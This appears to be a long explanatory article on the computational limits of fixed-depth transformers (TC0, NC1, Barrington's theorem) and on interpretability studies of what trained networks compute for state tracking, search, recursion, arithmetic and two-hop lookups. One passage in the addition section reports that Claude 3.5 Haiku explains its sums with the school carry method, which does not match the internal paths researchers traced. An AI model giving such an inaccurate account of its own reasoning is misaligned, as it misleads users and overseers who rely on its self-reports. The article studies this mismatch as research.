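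Once a circuit can count, it can also add up a long list of numbers in constant depth. It can then multiply two numbers in constant depth by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other at once and adding the results. Huang and colleagues also list division and sorting among the problems in TC0, so division can be done in constant depth even though people do long division as a loop.

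Each class in the table contains the one above it:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can compute a majority in about $\log n$ steps. Only the first inclusion has been proved strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out TC0 = P. If the two were equal, every problem with a reasonably fast algorithm could be solved in constant depth.

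### Why a transformer fits into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption was that the number of bits in the vector at each position grows only in proportion to $\log n$. This is enough to store a position number (20 bits for a million tokens) but not to copy the whole input into one vector.

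The proof replaces each operation of the network with a small circuit. Most operations involve only one position or a pair of positions, and therefore only $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$. These bits can take $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ different values, so a circuit can contain a table listing the output for each value. For 1,000 tokens and $c = 2$, the table has a million rows. Each row has an AND gate that outputs 1 when the input matches that row, and each output bit has an OR gate connected to the rows where that bit is 1. With a layer of NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth 3, whatever function the network has learned.

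The only operation that combines all $n$ positions is the sum in the attention step. Threshold circuits can add $n$ numbers in some constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as $d_\oplus$. One layer then consists of five stages:

1. Compare the query at every position with every key (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores, so that the weights can sum to one ($d_\oplus$).
3. Divide each score by this total and multiply it by its value (3).
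4. Add up the weighted values ($d_\oplus$).
5. Apply the feed-forward step (3).

The lookup of tokens and positions at the start adds another 3, so a network with $L$ layers has a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)L$$

With 32 layers, the circuit depth is $291 + 64d_\oplus$ for inputs of any length, although longer inputs need more gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for every input length. Theorists call such a family of circuits uniform. Without uniformity, a designer could build the answer to a different question into each circuit, including questions that no algorithm can answer.

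Extra width does not lift the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later extended the proof to networks whose residual stream grows as a power of $n$, and to inputs with that many filler tokens, which have no useful content but add positions to compute on. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 result that networks with such a wide residual stream can also solve every problem in TC0, so TC0 describes quite exactly what these networks can do.

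The proof works because so much of the network runs in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore suggested that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits, which they called a "parallelism tradeoff". They described the idea as speculative and added that the limits might help learning by leaving fewer solutions to search through.

Some newer recurrent layers nearly avoid the tradeoff. They update their hidden state only by multiplying it by a matrix and adding to it, with no nonlinear function between updates. Such updates are associative, so hardware can combine them in pairs, like the swaps in the cup game. This takes about $\log n$ rounds rather than a constant number, but is fast enough for training. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one such layer, Gated DeltaNet, adjusted so that one update can nearly swap two entries of the state,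 like two cups. It replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model. The hybrid trained at about the same speed and needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some attention layers were kept because a recurrent state of fixed size is poor at recalling details from a long text.

### Why five cups are harder than four

The problem is harder with five cups than with four because a sequence of five-cup shuffles can imitate a logic circuit, not because five cups have more possible arrangements (120 rather than 24).

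The word problem of a group is to decide whether the elements in a sequence combine to produce no change. In the cup game, this means that every cup ends where it started. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem for five cups is NC1-complete, meaning that it lies in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. Huang and colleagues state the general version, which covers every finite group that is not solvable.

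The main idea is to build an AND gate from shuffles. Number the places 1 to 5. Shuffle P moves the cups around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and shuffle Q moves them around 1→3→5→4→2→1. Now perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q. The effect depends on which shuffles take part:

- **Without P:** Q and its reversal cancel, so no cup moves.
- **Without Q:** P and its reversal cancel, so no cup moves.
- **With both:** the cup at place 1 moves to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. All five cups move, around the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1.

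The cups therefore move only if both P and Q take part. The combined effect is again a cycle through all five places, so after renumbering the places it can serve as P or Q in a larger gate. To make a NOT gate, a fixed shuffle at the end undoes the cycle, so the cups now move only if the condition is false. AND and NOT gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

Each AND gate uses each input's sequence twice, once forwards and once in reverse. Every level of gates therefore makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles. Each shuffle depends on only one bit of the original input.

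The construction fails with fewer than five cups because the shuffles eventually cancel, whatever the inputs are, when the pattern "P, Q, undo P, undo Q" is nested inside itself. This happens at the second level for three cups and at the third for four. Groups in which it happens at some level are called solvable.

Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five cups through any number of shuffles. The problem would then lie in TC0 by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, and so would every other problem in NC1 by Barrington's theorem. So no such transformer exists unless TC0 = NC1.

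Tracking five cups is a simple version of a common task called state tracking, in which a model has to work out the result of a long series of changes. Huang and colleagues give the examples of following characters through a story, pieces through a chess game and variables through a computer program.

### How safe is the conjecture?

Most theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls separating constant from logarithmic depth a fundamental open problem, and *Applicative theories can count* (November 2026) still lists TC0 versus NC1 as open.

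A conjecture can be false even if many researchers rely on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that certain puzzles cannot be solved much faster than by trying nearly every answer. *Shock, vindication, regret* (The Standard, 2026) reports that hundreds of studies had relied on it. OpenAI's method for one such puzzle, 3SAT, takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ time, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Podcast about the Topic*. The announcements do not directly concern TC0 and NC1, but they are a reason to keep the condition "unless TC0 = NC1" in the theorem.

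A proof of the separation may be far off, because theorists can prove very little about what circuits cannot do. According to the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, an argument in an OpenAI paper of November 24, 2026, implies that a general circuit needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates, for some positive constant $a$, to decide whether a list of $n$ items has duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* notes that earlier bounds for comparable problems had grown only in proportion to $n$. To separate NC1 from TC0, someone would have to show that some problem in NC1 needs more gates than any fixed power of $n$ when depth is constant.

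### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on transformers are proved outright, but they apply only to restricted networks or to enormous inputs. Some of these results concern hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position and so cannot average. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that such networks are very limited, and later work placed them in AC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal recount. Majority, the problem of deciding whether a text has more a's than b's, is provably outside AC0, so no fixed number of these layers can solve it at every length. An ordinary attention head can solve it by averaging.

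Rounding can also limit transformers to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this happens to transformers with ordinary attention if each number has a fixed number of bits, because they can't keep spreading their attention evenly as inputs grow longer. Taken literally, this result covers all real networks, which typically use 16 or 32 bits. But 11 bits are enough to number the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 could read, so at such lengths, letting the number of bits grow with $\log n$, as Merrill and Sabharwal do, is more realistic.

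For ordinary attention, early proofs covered only one layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot reliably apply two functions in a row if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) then proved the first unconditional limit for any constant number of layers.

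The task is a chain of lookups in an inconvenient order. A prompt might first list which airline flies from each city on each day, then list each customer's home city, and end by naming one customer and one day. The network has to find the customer's city, then the airline that flies from there on that day.

With pointer doubling, each customer's entry would look up the airline in advance. But here the day comes at the end of the prompt, and the causal mask hides it from the earlier entries, so each entry would have to collect the airlines for every possible day. Seven airlines might fit in the residual stream, but thousands of options would not.

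In the general task there are $L$ such lists. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as a round of messages between parts of the prompt. They show that after every round, many different versions of the remaining lists would still have produced the same messages. After $L$ rounds, the last position cannot tell apart lists that require different answers. A network with $H$ heads of size $d$ and $p$ bits per number therefore fails if

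$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

With one more layer, a transformer can do the task with a number of heads and a vector size that grow only as a power of $\log n$. Adding depth can therefore help far more than adding width. This conclusion requires no assumption about circuits, unlike Sanford and colleagues' limit for k-hop lookup.

However, the bound is far too weak to exclude a real network. For two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. GPT-3 has 96 heads of size 128, which at 16 bits gives a product of about 197,000. For a two-layer network with heads like these, the bound guarantees failure only when the prompt has more than $10^{1355}$ tokens.

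The proof also depends on the causal mask. Without it, every position could attend to the day from the start, and a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ would be enough. Chen and colleagues explain that proving a similar limit for networks without a mask would require a breakthrough in circuit theory.

### How little extra depth is enough

The TC0 limit applies when inputs can grow without bound. It does not prevent a 32-layer network from tracking five cups through 50 shuffles, or even 5,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results leave room for transformers to solve hard problems on short inputs. The limit also concerns getting every input right, not just most.

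Fixed depth does not explain every mistake that models make on tasks with many steps. Multiplication, for example, lies in TC0, so a shallow solution exists. A network that gets long products wrong may have failed to learn that solution, or may be too narrow for it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless offer their theorem as a justification for the difficulty that transformers had in multiplying numbers with several digits in experiments they mention.

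For problems outside TC0, the useful question is how fast the depth has to grow. Liu and colleagues' pairwise composition takes only $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers, but their network had no residual connections and relied on a special position encoding. In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal kept the residual connections and needed no special encoding. Their version takes

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

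layers to decide whether a finite-state machine accepts an input of $n$ tokens. This gives 29 layers for 64 tokens and 77 layers for 262,144. Every doubling of the length costs four more layers. A variant that repeats the same block of layers needs only one set of weights for all lengths.

They also measured how much depth trained networks need. The task was to report the result after each step in a sequence of even permutations of five elements, meaning those that consist of an even number of swaps. There are 60 of them, and they form a group that is not solvable, so Barrington's theorem applies. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 steps. For each depth they took the best training run and recorded the last step at which it still reached 95% accuracy. The results lay close to the line

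$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

On this line, 6 layers correspond to about 23 steps and 24 layers to about 310. Doubling the number of steps takes about five additional layers, slightly more than the four in the theoretical construction.

Width helped much less. In six-layer networks with a residual stream of 128 to 1,024 numbers, the length followed

$$n = 7.2 \log_2(\text{width}) - 41.7$$

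Doubling the width therefore added only about seven steps. If this trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about $2^{49}$ to reach 310 steps. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four widths, but it agrees with the theorem that a modest increase in width cannot replace depth.

In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal proposed such training runs as an informal test of the conjecture. If a network of fixed depth learned to track five elements and generalised perfectly to longer sequences, that would be some evidence that the problem lies in TC0. The networks in the 2025 experiments did not do this, but training can fail to find a solution that exists.

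Logarithmic depth is enough for some problems that are probably harder than five cups. One is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points, which is probably outside NC1. The solution in the 2025 paper repeatedly doubles the length of path it can detect, for all pairs of points at once. For each pair $i$ and $j$, it records whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ links connects them. To extend this to $2^{\ell+1}$ links, it checks every midpoint $k$ for a path from $i$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $j$. Each doubling takes two layers, one to test all the midpoints and one to combine the results, and the network has $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers in total for $n$ points.

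By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points, and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion. The obstacle is then the length of the input rather than the depth, because the network needs $n^3$ filler tokens, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

Some problems in P probably need much more depth than this. One example is deciding whether a conclusion follows from known facts and a list of rules. If every rule has a single condition, such as "if A, then C", the rules are links between points, and the problem is connectivity. If rules can have two conditions, such as "if A and B, then C", the problem becomes P-complete, meaning that every problem in P can be translated into it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even depth that grows as a power of $\log n$ is too small for it, unless every problem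 in P has a fast parallel solution. Most theorists doubt that, but nobody has disproved it.

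## What do trained networks compute in place of a loop?

A proof that a shallow solution exists gives weights for one possible network, but training may never reach them. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce errors on examples, and it isn't designed to produce pairwise composition or pointer doubling. To find out what networks learn, researchers train them on tasks with a known step-by-step solution, test them on new inputs, and then read or alter their internal vectors.

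### Shortcuts that training finds

Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 finite-state machines, including parity, the walker between two walls and shuffles of five objects. Each input was a random sequence of 100 instructions, and the network had to give the state after each one. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, and even with only two possible instructions there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sequences.

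For every machine, the best networks exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. They had at most 16 layers for 100 steps, too few to handle one step per layer, so they must have learned shortcuts. Networks generally needed more layers for machines in which the order of instructions matters, as the theory predicts. However, training was unreliable. The figures come from the best of 20 runs, and in some runs accuracy rose and later fell.

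The attention patterns of the network that tracked the walker resemble the solution Liu and colleagues had built by hand. A head in the first layer attends evenly to earlier positions, which is how a network computes running sums. In the fourth layer, one head attends to places where the walker touched the left wall, and another to places where it touched the right wall. Liu and colleagues did not claim that the whole network matched their construction. Attention patterns show where the network gets information, but not what it does with that information.

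### Shuffles composed in pairs

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested more directly which method a network uses. They further trained language models, such as the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models had to report the arrangement of the objects after each permutation.

The researchers examined the models with probes and patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the current arrangement, from the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Patching tests whether the network uses the information by overwriting some vectors with those from another run and checking whether the answer changes.

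For the patching test, Li and colleagues ran the network on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. During the second run, they replaced the vectors at one layer with those from the first run, from the first position up to some later one. The answer switched to that of the first sequence only if the replaced stretch reached far enough to include the effect of the first permutation. The stretch needed would grow by one position per layer if the network worked step by step, and would double with each layer if it composed permutations in pairs. In the trained networks, it doubled. The share of arrangements that the probes could read also grew roughly exponentially with depth, which is consistent with this result.

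Some networks combined pairwise composition with a simpler calculation of whether the overall result is even or odd. This parity depends only on the number of odd permutations, those made of an odd number of swaps, and knowing it rules out half of the possible arrangements. These networks computed parity in early layers, with heads that attended to the odd permutations, and found the rest of the answer by composing in pairs. With three objects, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even arrangements on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. Patching the middle layers of such a network could produce answers that were right except for their parity.

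The order of the training examples alone could determine whether a network learned plain pairwise composition or the parity method. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn pairwise composition if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity method, which usually did worse on longer sequences than pairwise composition. Networks using the parity method still computed the parity correctly at lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong.

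Li and colleagues found no network that worked step by step. They also found none that used only a constant number of layers, even for three objects, where a constant-layer method exists. They caution that their tests can rule methods out but cannot fully confirm one. For example, a network could show the doubling pattern and still differ from pairwise composition in its details.

### The same problem in ordinary English

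Those networks were trained on a single artificial task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied language models without such training. The test texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". The models were Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have roughly 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

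CodeLlama-13B seems to collect the information about a box only once the text names that box, whereas a conventional program would keep a list of all the boxes and update it after every sentence. At the last word of the text, probes for the location of each object the text had mentioned were right less than 30% of the time, when guessing would give about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model also does not go through the changes one after another in successive layers, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to read in early layers than its final contents.

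The model handles removal with a crude substitute for an update. In early layers it marks the removed object, and at the end this mark lowers the object's score, whichever box the question is about. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark, the model listed the object again. The method works on the original test texts because each object occurs only once in them. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text on which it should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object:

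| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark repaired between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two rows. It repaired only 24% of the smaller model's errors in the last row, where the correct answer also depends on which change came later. The larger model's 1% in that row suggests it represents the order to some extent.

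Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from Li and colleagues' models because the texts in Tang and colleagues' work name every object. A model can look up "peach" and collect the information about it, whereas a sequence of permutations contains no such names.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Path-finding also seems suited to a loop. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, 2024) trained a network with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

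The network searches backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 3 → 7 → 2 → 9, where 3 is the root and 9 the goal:

1. In layer 1, the second node of every link receives a copy of the first. The position that will predict the next node receives the goal, 9.
2. In layer 2, this position finds the link that ends in 9 and copies its starting node, 2.
3. In layer 3, it finds the link that ends in 2 and copies 7.
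4. In layer 4, it finds the link that ends in 7 and copies 3. This is the root, so the next node on the path is 7.

The heads in layers 2 to 6 act as an unrolled loop. Each has its own weights, but all of them learned to move one link up the tree, so the six-layer network can climb at most five links.

To check this description, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head computes that node and nothing else that matters, the swap should not affect the network's performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

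Longer paths need more than one climb, so other positions climb from other nodes while the last position climbs from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call these other positions register tokens. They hold items such as commas, whose content the network doesn't need, so there is room for partial results. If the last position has found B → C → G and a register token has found A → E → B, a later layer can join the two at B. Replacing the vectors at the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect at five, and a large effect on longer ones.

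When neither method reaches the root, the network guesses. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because these are more likely to lie on a long path than children that end a branch. Heads in the last two layers produce this preference by adding up scores over all the links. Each link raises the score of its starting node and lowers the score of its end node, except that a link from the current node doesn't lower the score of its end node. As a result, dead ends elsewhere in the tree get a negative score, inner nodes elsewhere get roughly zero, and only children of the current node that have children of their own get a clearly positive score.

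A network can search faster than one link per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes networks that keep, for each node, a set of nodes already found to be reachable from it. Each layer merges two overlapping sets, so the sets can double in size at every layer, as in pointer doubling. Brinkmann and colleagues' network used merging mainly to supplement its climb, perhaps because five links were enough for many paths in such small trees.

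### Partial rules for recursion

Adding 1 to a binary number is a simple case of recursion. If the last digit is 0, the procedure changes it to 1. If the last digit is 1, the procedure changes it to 0 and calls itself on the digits before it. For 1011, the procedure calls itself twice and gives 1100.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small networks on this task with numbers of up to 17 digits. The networks had two layers to read the number and two to write the answer. They learned to find the last 0, copy everything before it, replace it with 1, and fill the remaining places with 0s, which takes no recursion. For 1011, they copy the first 1, write another 1, and then write two 0s.

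The rule is correct for every number that contains a 0. The number 111 has no 0, and the correct answer, 1000, has an extra digit. The network always failed on such numbers. It typically wrote one 0 too few, giving 100, so that 7 plus 1 came out as 4. This type of mistake made up 91% of its failures, so Zhang and colleagues could predict most of them from the rule. They also confirmed the rule by changing the network's position information as it wrote, which made it start the final "1 and then 0s" in the wrong place.

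Small changes in training could change the rule the network learned. When the digits came in reverse order, the network wrote 0s up to the first 1 and then copied the rest. Inserting a 1 too early made it start copying early, which it did without a mistake in about 93% of cases. The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step, also affected whether the network developed a head that specialised in the recursive part.

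The networks did worse when a procedure had to call itself twice, as in listing the nodes of a tree. For example, a(c, t) is a tree with "a" at the top, "c" on its left and "t" on its right. A preorder traversal lists the top node first, then everything on the left, then everything on the right. This gives a, c, t, the order in which the letters already appear in the text, so a network can copy them and ignore the brackets. The networks learned to do this, even for new trees. An inorder traversal lists the top node between the left and right parts, which gives c, a, t. This requires finding where each part ends, and the networks failed completely on new trees.

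Zhang and colleagues found that networks could learn to carry out one step of the listing procedure, even when networks with the same training set-up failed at the whole procedure. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) reports that networks with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy on single steps of the binary task. Stacking $D$ such layers would handle $D$ nested calls, but networks trained on complete answers did not learn this solution.

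### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn addition as a loop over the digits: add the last digits, carry if necessary and move one column to the left. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers in one forward pass. They built a more readable copy of the model that replaced its neurons with 30 million features, many with a recognisable meaning. They then checked their findings by suppressing features in the original model.

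To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit. The second path behaves like a lookup table. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. If order doesn't matter, 55 entries cover every pair of last digits.

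The two partial results together determine the answer without a separate carry. If the estimate is from 91 to 99, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. The estimate is based on the full numbers, so it already includes the effect of the carry. Both paths write into the same residual stream, and the answer that both support ranks highest.

When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method, including the carried 1. This doesn't match the paths that Lindsey and colleagues found. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add by predicting correct sums, so the two need not agree. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method they used to find the paths gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

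Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier studied individual neurons in four open models, including Llama3-8B. In that model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the feed-forward steps in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they replaced all activity outside this circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each of those feed-forward steps, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

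Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the scores of some answers, and 158 gets the highest total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules supported the same result.

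Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They also tracked it through training in another model, Pythia-6.9B. At every stage they examined, from 23,000 training steps to the final 143,000, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics therefore did not replace an earlier, more orderly method, at least within that period.

The two accounts of addition are compatible. A rule for a range of results resembles the rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a rule for even or odd numbers gives some of the same information as the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their models read every number up to some limit as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

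### Longer and unusual inputs

A loop works for any number of repetitions because each one uses the same code. Learned shortcuts usually stop working on sequences somewhat longer than those in the training data, because these produce values that were rare or absent in training. For example, a shallow network can solve parity by counting "swap" instructions. In 100 instructions, each equally likely to be "swap" or "leave", the number of swaps is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. The network therefore sees almost no training examples with 90 swaps, although a loop that flips one bit at a time would handle them like any others.

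Liu and colleagues observed this failure. Their parity networks became less accurate as the share of swaps moved away from the one half used in training, and the errors were concentrated at unusual counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Unfamiliar position numbers were only part of the reason. Shifting the positions at random during training made these numbers familiar to the networks, which helped but did not solve the problem. LSTMs, the recurrent networks used for comparison, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests.

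The LSTMs were also better at learning from incomplete data. When the training examples for five-object shuffles left out many of the intermediate arrangements, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while the LSTMs still found one. Leaving out arrangements makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't change which solutions exist.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output each state as text and read it back before the next step, and made their attention favour recent positions. These networks learned the step-by-step loop and kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on inputs with unusual counts.

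Results from 2026 confirm the pattern for transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), transformers learned six tasks, including sorting and reversing a string, on inputs of up to 40 symbols, but did not reliably solve any of them on longer inputs. A network that reversed 40 symbols without error was at chance by 50. Two layers are enough for reversal, so a lack of depth does not explain the failure. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues rewrote permutation tracking as program code with occasional print statements that reveal a value. Transformers still failed, while recurrent networks with linear updates succeeded.

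*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that the difficulty of tracking variables depends on how they are updated. It trains networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tests them on up to 64,000. The changes are of four kinds: setting a constant once, overwriting a variable with a new value, changing a variable based on its old value (as in `x = x + 5`), and swapping two variables. On the first three kinds, transformers with rotary position encoding, a common way of bringing positions into attention, lasted until about ten times the training length, while those without position encoding deteriorated immediately beyond it. On swaps, the transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet networks stayed accurate up to 64,000 changes on the first three kinds, but on swaps the better variant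 lasted only to about ten times the training length.

The same benchmark includes four commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They did well on constants and overwritten variables, but their accuracy on the two harder kinds fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper describes them as reasoning models, which normally write intermediate text, so these results do not measure what a model can compute in a single forward pass.

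Some learned solutions also work on inputs longer than those seen in training. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that networks learn two different sorting methods, one of which also works on longer lists. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs exactly when a short program in their restricted version of RASP solves the task. A short program can't contain separate instructions for each length, so a network that learns it has a method for all lengths. Experiments support the conjecture, but it has not been proved.

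### Algorithms or collections of heuristics?

An algorithm, in the everyday sense, is a procedure whose steps build on one another to give the right answer for every permitted input. A heuristic is a rule that helps with some inputs. Researchers have found evidence of both in trained networks, sometimes in the same network.

The tree-climbing network strongly supports the first reading. Each layer depends on the node that the previous layer found, and a head's output can be replaced with one from a different tree as long as it stands for the same node. A loose collection of rules would be unlikely to pass this test. The shuffling networks also build larger results from smaller ones. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* cites further support from a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, which found that networks that generalise to longer inputs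 often contain compact RASP programs sufficient to explain their behaviour.

The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found have no fixed order, and removing one rule usually lowers accuracy without destroying the calculation. The removal mark in CodeLlama-13B is also a heuristic, since it doesn't depend on which box the text refers to. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason over several steps, describes a similar case in arithmetic. Models that answered without writing steps often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, which is wrong for subtraction. They did well when problems followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the statements came in random order.

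The failures at greater lengths don't settle the question. The adding circuit in a computer processor may handle only 64 binary digits, but engineers still say it carries out an addition algorithm. It is correct for every input within a known limit. The binary network of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, fails on numbers that contain no 0, even when they are as short as those it trained on. Such failures within the normal range are more useful for judging a learned method than the maximum length it can handle.

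A method that uses lookup tables can still be exact. The parity network that Liu and colleagues built by hand has separate neurons for every possible count, and it is exactly correct up to its maximum length. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, combining a lookup table for last digits with an estimate of the sum would be exact as long as the estimate is never off by five or more, but Lindsey and colleagues' case studies cannot establish this for all pairs of numbers.

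For addition, the disagreement continued through 2026. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites some studies that found mostly heuristics and others that found orderly paths for individual digits. Much of the dispute concerns the carry. A model that writes the leading digit first must account for carries from further right before it has written those digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) cites evidence that models look ahead only a few digits for such carries. It proposes that the network represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which it later rounds with some noise, rather than as a definite 0 or 1. On this view, a model could follow a sensible method and still make mistakes when the quantity is close to the rounding threshold.

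Probes can read information about carries from the residual stream, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that the work it reviews had not shown that models use this information. It finds no consensus on whether models rely more on heuristics or on abstract reasoning, and considers a mixture likely. A patching experiment could provide better evidence for addition. If researchers changed only the carry inside the network and the next digit of the answer changed by one, that would show that the network uses the carry to compute the answer.

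## Can a transformer call the same function twice?

When programmers need the same piece of code in several places, they write it once, as a function. This program uses one function twice to find the spouse of the person who performed the song "Imagine":

```
def lookup(entity, relation):
    return facts[entity, relation]

performer = lookup("Imagine", "performer")    # John Lennon
answer    = lookup(performer, "spouse")       # Yoko Ono
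```

The computer stores one copy of `lookup` and one table of facts. Each call passes the function an entity and a relation. The computer records its place in the program, jumps to the function's code, runs it, and returns to that place with the result. It can then jump to the same code again, this time with "John Lennon" as the entity.

A layer's weights are the nearest thing a transformer has to stored code. The layer applies them to every position at once, but it can't apply them to its own output within a single forward pass. If layer 10 can turn "Texas" into "Austin" at one position, it can do so at any other position in the same pass. But if the network computes "Texas" only in layer 20, it can't send the result back to layer 10, so it needs another copy of the fact about Austin in layer 21 or above.

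### Two facts in a row

Researchers test this with two-hop questions, where the network must look up one fact and use it to look up a second. The entity that links the two facts, such as John Lennon in the example above, is called the bridge entity. These questions make a good test because they require the same fact at a different depth than a direct question does. The network has "Texas" from the start in "the capital of Texas is", but only after the first lookup in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

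Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas in one forward pass. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

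The researchers also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a version of the sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later part of the circuit therefore behaves like a function that takes a state as its argument. When the replacement was not a US state, though, they sometimes had to insert its features more strongly to change the answer.

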